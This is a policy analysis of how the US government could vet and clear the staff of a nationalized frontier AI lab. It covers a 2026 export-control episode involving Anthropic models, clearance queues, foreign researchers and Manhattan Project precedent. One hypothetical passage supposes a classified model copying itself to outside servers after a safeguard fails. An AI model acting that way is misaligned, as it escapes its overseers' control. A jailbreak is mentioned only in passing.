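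Anthropic and most reporters used the term "foreign nationals", which would ordinarily include green-card holders. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, instead uses the legal term "foreign person", as does Just Security. If "foreign person" is correct, the order didn't cover permanent residents. In the imaginary lab's middle case, it would have covered the 240 people on visas but not the other 160 non-citizens.

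The order's legal basis was shaky. According to the trade site Cyber Security News, the order rested on two powers, one over emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and one over technology that might reach foreign military intelligence. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before. Other specialists told Reuters that customers use AI models remotely, and that the export rules don't control remote access. That objection is strong for a customer typing questions into a website, but probably weaker for an employee who can open the source code or copy the weights. Commerce has since regulated some remote access, in a rule BIS (2026) announced on November 15, but the announcement describes chips and servers rather than models.

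Other labs immediately saw the threat to their own staff. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which drew on The Information's reporting. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that, as a general policy, the rule might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them. That seems exaggerated, since a lab could continue with its citizens and permanent residents and apply for licenses for the others, though it would be smaller and slower.

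The two sides never agreed on how serious the problem was. Administration officials complained that Anthropic had not taken the jailbreak seriously. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws, but it also trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Its technical staff met officials almost daily.

On June 26 Lutnick partly relented. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff had therefore been cut off from Mythos for 14 days. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days a foreign employee could legally use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which Anthropic had made safe enough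 for the public.

On June 30, eighteen days after his first letter, Lutnick withdrew all the controls, including those on deemed exports. He wrote on X that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. It also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them.

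### What 18 days can show

The episode is good evidence that the government can act quickly. Officials reached the foreign staff of a leading lab in one evening by letter, without a new law or a change of ownership. A future administration that wanted to exclude foreign researchers could start the same way, although a lab that challenged it in court might win.

This episode is poor evidence of how much research a longer exclusion would prevent. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to two finished models, but the company kept all its other models running. Published descriptions of the order mention the models but not the unpublished methods and experiments behind the next one. Classification could also cut off access to those, for months or years. The employees knew that negotiations were under way, so they had good reason to wait instead of looking for another job.

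Anthropic did not describe any effect on its research in either of its public statements. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused* reports that employees debated the government's motives and that one wondered whether officials wanted the company to exist at all. But low morale can't be attributed to the restriction on foreign staff alone, because Anthropic's customers also lost access to its newest product that month, just before a planned sale of shares.

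The early return of Mythos 5 to foreign employees is weak evidence that officials would also make room for them in a nationalized project. In June the government said it was worried that outsiders could misuse the models, which a new filter could address. Officials would take over a lab out of fear that someone inside might give its secrets to China, and filtering a model's answers would not remove that risk.

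## How long would it take to clear a lab's staff?

An American at a frontier lab would probably wait eight months to a year for Top Secret access to a compartmented program. If a whole lab applied at once, the last people might wait a year and a half. The government has recently made background investigations much faster, but contractors now wait even longer for a decision after the investigation ends.

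### The steps for a citizen

An employer has to sponsor a researcher for a clearance and show that the job requires access to classified information. If the lab stayed private, the company would first need a facility clearance, a finding that officials may trust it with classified contracts. Before granting one, officials examine who owns and influences the company.

The officials would have a lot to examine at frontier labs, which have large foreign investors (the Japanese firm SoftBank is one of OpenAI's biggest) and customers all over the world. A company must also disclose its agreements with foreign persons. At a March meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, contractors complained that this disclosure alone takes months of internal coordination.

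DCSA handles facility clearances and may not have the staff to take on several labs at once. GAO, Congress's auditor, held 12 focus groups on how DCSA oversees cleared companies, and participants in all 12 described a staff shortage at one of its oversight centers. If the government bought a lab outright, researchers who became federal employees could skip the facility clearance step.

Each employee then fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, foreign contacts, drug use and debts, going back ten years for some questions. Investigators send back about 3 percent of cases for problems such as missing fingerprints, which delays those cases by 12.5 days on average.

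DCSA carries out about 95 percent of the government's background investigations. Its investigators check police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and the applicant's friends, neighbors, colleagues and former employers. An official called an adjudicator then compares the results with written guidelines and decides whether to grant the clearance.

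For compartmented access, the agency that controls the program must then approve each person separately, and some agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), also require a polygraph. Much of the delay at this stage seems to come from paperwork. One part of the Air Force cut its processing time for compartmented access by 60 to 80 percent in a pilot project. A Pentagon official told NISPPAC that this recovered about $100 million a year that the government had been paying for contractors to sit idle.

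Staff might also be cleared before their building is approved for classified work. Contractors told the committee that official approval of a secure facility takes 12 to 18 months. DCSA needs another 64 days on average to authorize a classified computer system. Companies usually have to complete these steps in sequence, so the same Pentagon official thought 48 months was a reasonable estimate for a company to get from a defined government requirement to compartmented work. A lab that moved into an existing government site would avoid much of this, but few such sites have the computing power to train a frontier model.

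### Official waiting times

DCSA's September 2026 averages for contractor employees, which ClearanceJobs (a recruitment site for people with clearances) published, are the closest match to lab staff:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Adjudication now takes longer than investigation at both levels. The totals don't include compartmented access or a polygraph.

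Projected times for the whole executive branch are much shorter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) projects that, for April to June 2026, clearances will take 146 days in the category that includes Top Secret and 82 days in the one that includes Secret. The council's targets are 75 and 40 days. But the projections exclude the slowest tenth of cases, which DCSA's contractor averages include. Staff of a lab that the government had bought might still be cleared faster than contractors, though the gap is probably smaller than the difference between 146 and 243 days suggests.

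Older figures need even more caution. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analyzed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 percent or more. Much of what agencies told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took.

In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI estimated that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that Top Secret with compartmented access takes at least six months and often a year or more. The institute was studying how to bring AI experts into government during a crisis, so its estimate covers nearly the same group of people. It fits the DCSA data fairly well, since a 243-day clearance plus a few months of compartmented processing comes to most of a year.

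DCSA's backlog of pending investigations fell from 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 by the middle of the year. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) has a higher figure for mid-2026, more than 152,000. The difference may come from follow-up checks on people who already hold clearances, which tripled to 27,000 in a single quarter.

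### What would trouble the adjudicators?

Adjudicators use 13 guidelines that the director of national intelligence issued in December 2016. The adjudicators are supposed to weigh a person's whole life, so in most cases no single answer decides the outcome.

Foreign relatives would probably be the biggest obstacle to clearing a lab's staff, since adjudicators share Harris and Harris's worry about pressure through family abroad. Parents in Hangzhou would concern adjudicators far more than parents in Toronto. Strong ties to the United States, such as a spouse and children here or many years of residence, count in the applicant's favor.

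The same guideline covers property and investments abroad. Highly paid researchers have an advantage here, because adjudicators consider whether a foreign asset is large enough to influence its owner. A $200,000 share in a family apartment in Shenzhen gives China little leverage over an engineer with $5 million in American stock, but it might give China more leverage over a junior employee with student loans.

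Dual citizenship doesn't disqualify anyone by itself. Hiding it can, and so can acting in another country's interest against that of the United States.

The effect of drug use on a clearance is harder to predict. Federal law bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, including marijuana in states that allow it. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others overlook use from several years ago. Some can grant a waiver to a person they badly need, but they do so without consistent standards. The institute expects the rules to disqualify or discourage some experts from Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. Lying about drug use on the questionnaire is a separate problem, and often more serious than the use itself.

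Applicants must also list foreign nationals with whom they have close and continuing contact, and lab staff would have more of them to list than employees of most defense contractors. At a lab where 40 percent of the researchers are not citizens, even an engineer who has never lived abroad may have to list her boyfriend, two roommates and several friends. None of them is likely to keep her from getting a clearance, but investigators may want to ask about each one.

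### Few refusals, many delays

Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Pentagon office that hears contractors' appeals, told NISPPAC in March 2026 that about 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. When the government intends to refuse a contractor's employee a clearance, it must send a statement of reasons, which the person can contest. His office reviewed 1,024 of these statements in a year and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate.

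At a 2 percent refusal rate, 60 out of 3,000 people would be refused. The number at a lab would probably be higher, because Russell-Hunter's figure includes people who already held clearances, and people who expect to fail tend not to seek jobs that need one. After a takeover, everyone would have to apply, including those who joined an AI company partly because it didn't ask about drug use. Even a 10 percent refusal rate would exclude fewer people than the citizenship rule.

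Delay would affect far more of them. From April to June 2026, the fastest 90 percent of investigations in the category that includes Top Secret took 67 days on average, while all investigations together averaged 82. The average for the slowest tenth follows from those two numbers:

(82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 217 days

The slowest tenth therefore spent about seven months under investigation before an adjudicator looked at the file. The council doesn't publish who these people are, but they probably include many naturalized citizens and people who have lived abroad for long periods, because checking someone's history in another country takes longer. Labs employ many such people, so a lab's average time would probably be longer than the government's.

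### A queue of 3,000 people

Suppose 3,000 American employees apply for Top Secret clearances on the day of a takeover. Every case takes at least six months, and from then on officials finish 250 a month. The first employees get their clearances at month 6. Working through 3,000 cases at that rate takes twelve months, so the last employees get theirs at month 18. The average wait is twelve months:

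3,000 people × 12 months = 36,000 staff-months

That equals 3,000 years of one person's work, although interim clearances could recover some of it.

If officials put 300 key people first, roughly the size of the core team in Aschenbrenner's scenario, all 300 would have clearances soon after month 7. Their average wait would fall from 12 months to 6.6, while the average for the other 2,700 would rise by about 18 days. The total waiting time would still be 36,000 staff-months, but the lab would get its most important people back much earlier. Giving them priority seems clearly worthwhile if managers can agree on who the 300 are.

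Extra capacity and a shorter minimum both reduce the total:

| Case | First clearance | Last clearance | Staff-months of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | Month 6 | Month 18 | 36,000 |
| 500 completions a month | Month 6 | Month 12 | 27,000 |
| 750 completions a month | Month 6 | Month 10 | 24,000 |
| Three-month minimum | Month 3 | Month 15 | 27,000 |
| Three-month minimum and 500 a month | Month 3 | Month 9 | 18,000 |

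Doubling capacity saves as much time as halving the minimum wait, but it doesn't shorten the wait for people at the front of the queue. Even with unlimited capacity, the lab would still lose 18,000 staff-months if the minimum were six months.

The assumption of 250 a month may be too pessimistic. The Energy Department, which Harris and Harris consider the most likely home for a project, made 9,265 initial Top Secret decisions on its contractors' staff in 2025, or about 770 a month. According to The Cipher Brief's *A Background Check Logjam is a National Security Problem*, a former DCSA director said the agency received 10,000 to 11,000 new applications a week, so 3,000 cases would equal about two days of applications.

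Adjudication is a tighter constraint. In February 2026, about 3,000 contractor employees had been investigated and were waiting for a Top Secret adjudication. Adding the staff of a single large lab would double that number.

### How much AI changes in six months

An American who applied for a Top Secret clearance on June 12, 2026, the day the government restricted Anthropic's models, would receive it on February 10, 2027, if the case took the contractor average of 243 days. By early December, two months before then, the leading labs had told the NSA that their models could plausibly break encryption.

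By the time a researcher came back from a year's wait for clearance, the people cleared first would have rewritten much of the code, and some of her half-finished experiments would no longer be worth finishing. The delay would therefore set her work back by more than a year, though nobody has measured how quickly a frontier researcher's knowledge goes out of date.

The encryption problem also led to the first serious talk of clearances for AI researchers. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a December 6 Reuters report that the NSA was considering a clearance requirement for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. The agency was also considering limits on how far commercial users could probe encryption for flaws, and a rule that it see any significant findings first. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter and could not establish whether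 the proposals would become formal rules, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

According to the same sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The companies stopped before any rule existed, and no lab had changed owners.

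In this case, Anthropic's pause began months before anyone could apply for a clearance. If a clearance rule took effect on January 1, 2027, a cryptographer who applied that day would return around the beginning of September, almost a year after the pause began. Only a small number of people at each lab do this work, so almost all of the delay would come from the minimum time each case takes rather than from a long queue.

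Constantin notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The rule would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, and the NSA would also face a legal obstacle, because classification doesn't normally cover research a company pays for itself. So the episode is decent evidence that labs will stop a line of work when a security agency asks, but weaker evidence that a broad clearance requirement is coming.

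### Would wartime priority shorten the wait?

Supporters of a takeover can reply that these are peacetime numbers. A president who considered AI a national emergency could have lab staff processed first and assign extra investigators. Money wouldn't be a problem, since a first Top Secret clearance costs the government a little over $5,000, or about $15 million for 3,000 people. Agencies can already pay more for priority processing.

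Recent experience gives this reply some support, because DCSA has cut both its backlog and its investigation times without a war. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), DCSA reduced its pending investigations by 56 percent between January and the end of 2025. The time for the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 days by the spring of 2026.

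But contractors didn't get the full benefit, because as investigators cleared their backlog, more cases were left waiting for adjudication. Between the end of September 2025 and late February 2026, contractors' pending Top Secret investigations fell from 12,300 to 4,900, while their pending Top Secret adjudications rose from 1,600 to 3,000. Pending Secret adjudications more than doubled, to 9,100. The fastest 90 percent of contractors' Top Secret cases still took an average of 227 days in late 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). DCSA has since changed how it calculates the average, so it is hard to tell whether contractors' total wait has shortened.

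The government's clearance backlog peaked at about 725,000 cases in 2018, and officials took roughly two years to bring it down to normal. But ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2024) reports that by late 2024 the average time for a contractor's Top Secret clearance had risen back to 249 days, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose steadily from fiscal year 2022 to 2025.

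National-security work doesn't automatically get priority, either. In September 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Its acting director said he was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff. A nationalized lab's staff would take priority over most of these hires, but they would compete with the military and other agencies, whose requests had already surged that year.

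AI might speed up clearances. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta 2026) quotes a DCSA official who described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that staff then review. Three months later, the average Top Secret investigation of a contractor's employee still took 97 days, so the "hours" probably refer to particular checks rather than entire investigations. DCSA also plans to make video interviews the default, which would save investigators a lot of driving.

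The government could probably clear a few hundred priority staff in three or four months if it assigned investigators and adjudicators to them full time. People with simple backgrounds might take less time. Clearing 3,000 that quickly would require every stage to speed up at once, which neither of the two drives achieved. Investigators could also save time by checking less, but that would defeat much of the purpose of clearing staff.

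The government could avoid most of the wait by starting the clearance process before the takeover. The Institute for Law & AI proposes something like this for emergencies, with outside experts who get clearances in advance and keep their ordinary jobs until the government calls them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting designed for access to sensitive AI among the field's priorities, though the leaders consulted did not rank it in the top ten. Officials could begin with the few hundred people they would need first. However, they would have to start at least six months ahead, and a sudden wave of clearance forms at OpenAI or Anthropic would reveal the planned takeover, including to Chinese intelligence.

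## What work could people do before a clearance, or without one?

An American researcher with a simple background could probably start some classified work on an interim clearance within a month or two of applying. Most non-citizens could keep working only if the government left part of the lab's research unclassified. The law contains several other routes to classified work for people without a clearance, but each helps only a handful of people or takes years.

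### Interim clearances

To get an interim clearance, an American fills in the usual questionnaire. Officials read the answers, check citizenship and fingerprints and search a few databases, and if nothing worries them they can grant access without waiting for the interviews. DCSA automatically considers contractor employees for an interim clearance when they apply for a clearance. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that an interim clearance can shorten the wait by several months.

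For a whole lab, the saving could be large. In the queue of 3,000 Americans described in the previous section, the average wait was 12 months. If 60 percent of them (a guess) got interim clearances after two months, each would gain about ten months:

1,800 people × 10 months = 18,000 staff-months

That is half of all the time the queue would otherwise cost.

How much research they could do in those months is less certain. An interim Top Secret clearance gives access to most Top Secret information, but not to compartmented information, which core work on an AI project would very likely require. The project's managers would have to approve people whose vetting was unfinished. Agencies differ a lot in how they treat interim holders, and one expert told the institute that some restrict them so heavily that the clearance is hardly worth having. Clinton's order on access also limits temporary access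 to identified categories of information, which is easier to arrange for labeled documents than for a shared codebase.

Naturalized citizens would probably gain least from interim clearances. An official who reads on a questionnaire that an applicant's parents live in Hangzhou can wait for the full investigation before granting a clearance, and those investigations tend to be slow. Officials can also withdraw an interim clearance at any time, without the appeal they must offer when they refuse a final clearance. If they eventually refused final clearances to 2 percent of the 1,800 people, 36 would by then have spent months reading the project's secrets. The number might be lower, since the early checks would stop the obvious cases.

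### One-time and emergency access

Someone who already has a clearance can sometimes see information one level higher for a short period, up to 180 days under Clinton's order. This would help very few lab staff, because few have any clearance. Google is a partial exception. It already handles classified data, while newer labs may lack the facilities, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a 2025 study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues for the research organization RAND.

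A different rule covers emergencies and has no citizenship requirement. Under the main executive order on classification, which Obama signed in 2009, an agency head may disclose classified information to an ineligible person to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. For example, if a classified model started copying itself to outside servers, and the only engineer who understood the failed safeguard was a Canadian whom the project had excluded, the agency head could have her briefed that same day.

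But she would be looking at code she had not seen for months. Agencies must also tell as few people as possible and disclose as little as possible, so no project could employ its foreign researchers this way.

### When an ally vouches for its own citizens

American agencies regularly share secrets with foreigners whom allied governments have cleared. For example, Britain vets one of its officials and sends a written assurance, and American officials then show that person information approved for release to Britain. British, Canadian and Australian officers work inside US military commands under arrangements like this. If the ally has already vetted the person, access might take only weeks.

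Allies use these arrangements for people they send. A British engineer who took a job at OpenAI works for an American company, so under the contractor rules he is a candidate for a limited access authorization. To come under one of these arrangements, he might have to join a British government body and return on loan, and Britain would need to be a partner in the project.

A British engineer working in the United States might also fail his own country's vetting. Britain usually expects about ten years of residence for its highest clearance, because its investigators have to check the applicant's background too. An engineer who left Cambridge for San Francisco in 2018 has spent most of the past decade outside Britain.

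US arms export rules offer a looser model. Just Security describes a provision that lets certain companies share controlled technical data with foreign employees if the host government has cleared them or the company has screened them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The provision covers foreign companies' own staff, so a lab in California could not use it directly. But it shows that American regulators sometimes accept a check on a person's conduct instead of relying on nationality.

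### Faster citizenship

A few green-card holders would become eligible for citizenship just by waiting. If the 160 in the imaginary lab's middle case got their green cards at an even rate over the past five years, about 32 would reach the five-year mark in the year after a takeover. They would then wait some months for the government to process their citizenship applications before they could join the queue for a clearance.

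Federal law lets the government waive most of the residence requirement for citizenship for someone who has made an "extraordinary contribution" to national security or intelligence work, but Congress capped this at five people a year. At that rate, naturalizing the imaginary lab's 400 non-citizens would take 80 years. Another law lets the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year, including relatives, as permanent residents, but they would still have to become citizens.

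The fastest existing path to citizenship is military service. A non-citizen who serves honorably during a period of hostilities can naturalize without the five-year wait, and sometimes without a green card. The current period officially began on September 11, 2001. Between 2008 and 2016, a Pentagon program called MAVNI used this rule to recruit more than 10,000 non-citizens with medical or language skills. A president could try to revive the program for AI researchers and enlist them as reservists.

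That might go the way MAVNI did. The Pentagon stopped taking recruits through the program because it was worried about infiltration, and new background checks left many who had already enlisted waiting for years. One recruit, Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese engineering student in Chicago, was working for Chinese intelligence. He told an undercover agent that he would look for a job at the CIA, the FBI or NASA once he had citizenship and a clearance. A jury convicted him in 2022.

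In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI called for an accelerated pathway to citizenship. A pathway broad enough to matter for the labs would need an act of Congress, because both the five-year wait and the caps are in statute. The citizenship rule for clearances is only in an executive order, so a president could give a foreign researcher access to secrets sooner than citizenship.

### A classified core and an unclassified outer part

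Classifying less would keep the most people working. The government could put the most sensitive research in a classified core and require no clearance for the rest of the lab. The unclassified part could open on the first day. It would employ non-citizens permanently, and citizens could work there while they waited for clearances.

Whether a job can sit outside depends on whether it requires the newest model's weights or unpublished methods. A plausible division looks like this:

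| Work | What it requires | Where it would go |
|---|---|---|
| Building products on released models | The same access customers have | Outer part |
| Safety research on older or openly published models | Weights that are already public or less sensitive | Outer part |
| Collecting and cleaning training data | Sometimes the recipe for mixing the data | Either |
| Testing a new model for dangerous abilities | Permission to question the model | Either, depending on the answers |
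| Serving the newest model to customers cheaply | Its weights and design | Core |
| Studying the newest model's internal workings | Its weights | Core |
| Designing and running the next big training run | Weights and unpublished methods | Core |

Serving models to customers would be hard to leave to uncleared staff, because engineers who make a model cheaper to run need to know how it is built. If the government classified the newest model, the lab would have to either sell access to an older one or move much of its commercial engineering into the project's classified core.

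Researchers who run experiments on the newest model are the hardest to place without a clearance. An interface can stop a researcher from copying the weights, but she has to see the results of her training runs to decide what to try next. If she learns that a small change to the training method cuts the cost of a run by a third, she already knows something the project needs to keep secret. Managers could show her only her own results, but she might then repeat failures that a colleague has already recorded.

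Debugging makes a boundary even harder to maintain. When a large training run suddenly gets worse, the cause might be bad data, a faulty chip or a flaw in the training method. The team can't tell which until people who know each part have looked at the same logs. If the data engineer is outside the core, the team must either show her the logs or take longer to fix the run.

A researcher in the outer part could instead test ideas on small models and pass the promising ones to the core. This would preserve some useful work, but many ideas that work on small models fail at full scale, and nobody in the core could tell her whether hers had. If an idea did work, officials might classify it, and she would lose access to her own line of research. Because the field moves fast, her knowledge of the models would gradually fall about two years behind.

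A split still looks better by headcount. If 300 of the imaginary lab's 1,000 technical jobs go into the core and non-citizens are spread evenly across the staff, the core loses 120 non-citizens and the other 280 keep their jobs. Citizens from the outer part could fill some of the 120 vacancies if they had the right skills.

A split wouldn't let a classified core start work on the first day, because none of its 180 citizens would have a clearance yet. Officials could leave the core unclassified for several months, guard it with ordinary security and export-control rules, and classify it once enough of its staff had clearances. This would give a rival more time to steal from the core, but it seems better than having nobody in it, unless officials already have evidence of a theft in progress.

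### Checking people according to what they can reach

The outer part would need rules too, especially if the government put export controls on the models. Other industries already manage foreign staff with technology control plans. The Commerce Department looks for plans that include management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Employees who never handle controlled technology mostly work as they did before.

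Khawam and Schnabel adapted this model to AI labs in July 2026, in the Just Security essay. They would match the depth of each check to the damage the person could do:

- Most employees would face only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber abilities, would also go through a review of their foreign contacts.
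- The few who could move raw model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the strictest vetting. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire, go through continuous checks, and be judged on factors borrowed from the government's clearance guidelines, such as foreign influence and money troubles.

Khawam and Schnabel also want labs to record what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. Defense contractors log who opened which file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. The records would discourage misuse and help labs spot violations and report them to regulators.

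A private lab could probably start the light checks within weeks, because comparing names with a public list requires no new law. The plan would let visa holders do most jobs, though some would still need export licenses.

The middle group may be much bigger than the plan implies. Labs often let their own staff use new models before release, including to write code. If "those who query unreleased models" means nearly every engineer, the lab has to either pay for a contacts review of each one or take the newest models away from most of its staff. The logs would also become a target, because they would record what every researcher was working on.

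A technology control plan can't give anyone access to classified information, so a Chinese researcher who had passed the strictest check would still be outside a classified core. Khawam and Schnabel designed their plan for private labs and argue for it as an alternative to exclusion. A president willing to change the citizenship rule could base a new one on their tiers.

### Vetting before a takeover

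Much of this checking could happen while the labs are still private. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the agencies involved 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. Trump signed it on June 5, 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, alongside sharing intelligence on threats and strengthening the security of data centers, so the agencies could meet the deadline without helping to vet anyone.

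That deadline was October 3. No agency or lab appears to have announced any vetting under the memorandum, although the memorandum doesn't require a public report on the partnerships and provides for a classified annex. At the end of November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were still urging the U.S. government to treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

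State law is one reason a lab might want the government's help with background checks. If a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character and background, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get the person's written consent. The person can also ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because an employer shouldn't give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it describes.

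Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive material and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the California procedures for a defined set of sensitive jobs. Either change would make confidential checks easier, but an employee who lost her job over a mistaken database entry might never find out what the mistake was.

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could vet lab staff. One is to extend ordinary clearances to staff whose work matters to the country, even if they have no federal contract, though this would cover only citizens. Another is to run selected parts of a background investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence agencies, and share the findings with the lab without issuing a clearance. That could cover foreign nationals, but DCSA would need new legal authority and new procedures.

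The third option is much simpler. A lab would submit the names of people seeking sensitive jobs, and an agency would compare them with security databases and answer pass or fail. Chemical plants once submitted names for a similar check against the terrorist watchlist, and the program found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Name checks can be quick, and they work for non-citizens. They also produce false alarms, and they catch only people the government already suspects, so they would miss a researcher whom Chinese intelligence first approaches after the check.

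Gekker and colleagues go further and propose clearance-like levels inside private labs. An employee's level would determine which models, code and discussions they could access, and the lab would repeat background checks periodically and whenever an employee's access changed. The industry and government leaders they consulted ranked the proposal tenth among the field's priorities for cost-effectiveness, but outside the top ten for importance. Some of the paper's writers work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to labs. They disclose that several of their recommendations could bring it business, but they don't list background checks as one of them.

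They also want labs to obtain facility clearances, which could save months after a takeover. A lab needs one to bid for classified contracts anyway, so getting one early would be a less obvious sign of a coming takeover than thousands of personal clearance applications. The paper also describes the drawbacks of excessive personal checks, which can slow research, put off talented people, and leave a system dependent on the one or two employees allowed to access it.

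The SL5 Task Force is working on a security standard for labs that would include this kind of vetting among other defenses. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the top of a scale developed at RAND and means protection against states that can spend billions of dollars on an attack. According to Just Security, the standard applies stricter vetting, monitoring and access controls to more sensitive jobs. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab could reach Level 3, which defends against moderately skilled attackers, in about one year, but that Level 5 would take at least five years and need government support.

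Five years is far longer than any plausible absorption period, but secure buildings and hardware probably account for most of the delay. A lab could sort its jobs by sensitivity long before those were ready, and would then know which 300 people to put forward for clearance first.

For citizens, the most complete form of advance vetting is the pre-cleared reserve corps that the Institute for Law & AI proposes. Members would train together and receive pay and job protection similar to military reservists'. They could start work within days of a crisis, while even fast-track federal hiring usually takes three to six months. The institute calls the corps the one reform that might meet the need for outside experts by itself, but intends it for short emergencies, not for permanently staffing a lab.

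Reservists could have financial conflicts of interest. Many researchers own stock or options in the labs that employ them, and federal law restricts officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. Few people would sell their shares in Anthropic for a few weeks of government service. A full takeover might remove the conflict by buying out the shares. Otherwise, it would arise as soon as a reservist from one lab had to help supervise another.

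Trump's memorandum orders a version of the idea. It gave the head of the Office of Personnel Management until October 3 to "initiate efforts to establish" a national security reserve of AI experts from outside government. It doesn't specify how many people would join or whether they would get clearances in advance. Without clearances, the reserve would provide little more than a list of people to contact.

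Advance vetting would therefore help citizens more than non-citizens. A citizen could gain a clearance, or at least a recent investigation that officials might be able to reuse. A non-citizen would have only a favorable file, which might support an export license or a limited access authorization but would not satisfy the citizenship rule.

### Who could do which work

The table applies all these arrangements to the imaginary lab's middle case, with a classified core and an outer part under export control.

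| Group | People | Outer part | Classified core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens waiting for clearances | 600 | Yes | Interim clearance, perhaps within two months |
| Green-card holders | 160 | Yes | Limited access authorization for some, or citizenship first |
| Visa holders from close allies | 48 | With a license or exception | Limited access authorization, or an assurance if their government joins the project |
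| Visa holders from other countries | 72 | With a license or exception | Limited access authorization, case by case |
| Visa holders from countries of concern | 120 | With an individual license, if officials grant one | Almost none |

Half of the green-card holders, 80 people, come from countries of concern, and citizenship is their only realistic way into the core. A Chinese researcher who got her green card four years ago might get into the core within two or three years. One who got hers last year would need about six, and by then the project might have achieved its aim or failed.

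The 120 visa holders from countries of concern have no normal route into the core. They can almost never get limited access authorizations, they don't yet have the green card that starts the wait for citizenship, and no allied government can vouch for them. They could work in the outer part if they got licenses. If the government classified the whole codebase, or applied arms export rules to the outer part, they would have no research to do at the lab.

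## How did the Manhattan Project bring in foreign scientists?

The Manhattan Project judged foreign scientists individually and took large risks to recruit them. Citizens of enemy countries did some of its most important work. The British government vouched for about two dozen scientists who came to the project's bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, was spying for the Soviet Union. But at least two other Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were Americans by birth, so a citizenship rule would not have kept them out.

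### How the project checked people

At the start of 1942, university laboratories were doing the bomb research with very little security. James Conant, the Harvard president who helped run the program, sent an Army lawyer named John Lansdale to Berkeley in civilian clothes to see how much he could learn. Lansdale (1987), in *John Lansdale, Jr. -- Military Service*, recalls that a construction superintendent told him the physicists were after a "new explosive". He also found that he could easily have stolen the blueprints for their new particle accelerator. Soon afterwards he returned in uniform and read the staff extracts from his diary.

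The Army took over the program that September under General Leslie Groves, who put Lansdale in charge of security. Lansdale writes that Army units did the clearance investigations with help from FBI files, and that nobody had told the FBI about the project before the Army took over. This contradicts AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), which says that the FBI checked the backgrounds of all the project's employees, nearly 129,000 people at its peak. Clearing a recruit could often take several weeks, according to the Nuclear Museum, whereas a contractor's Top Secret clearance now takes about eight months.

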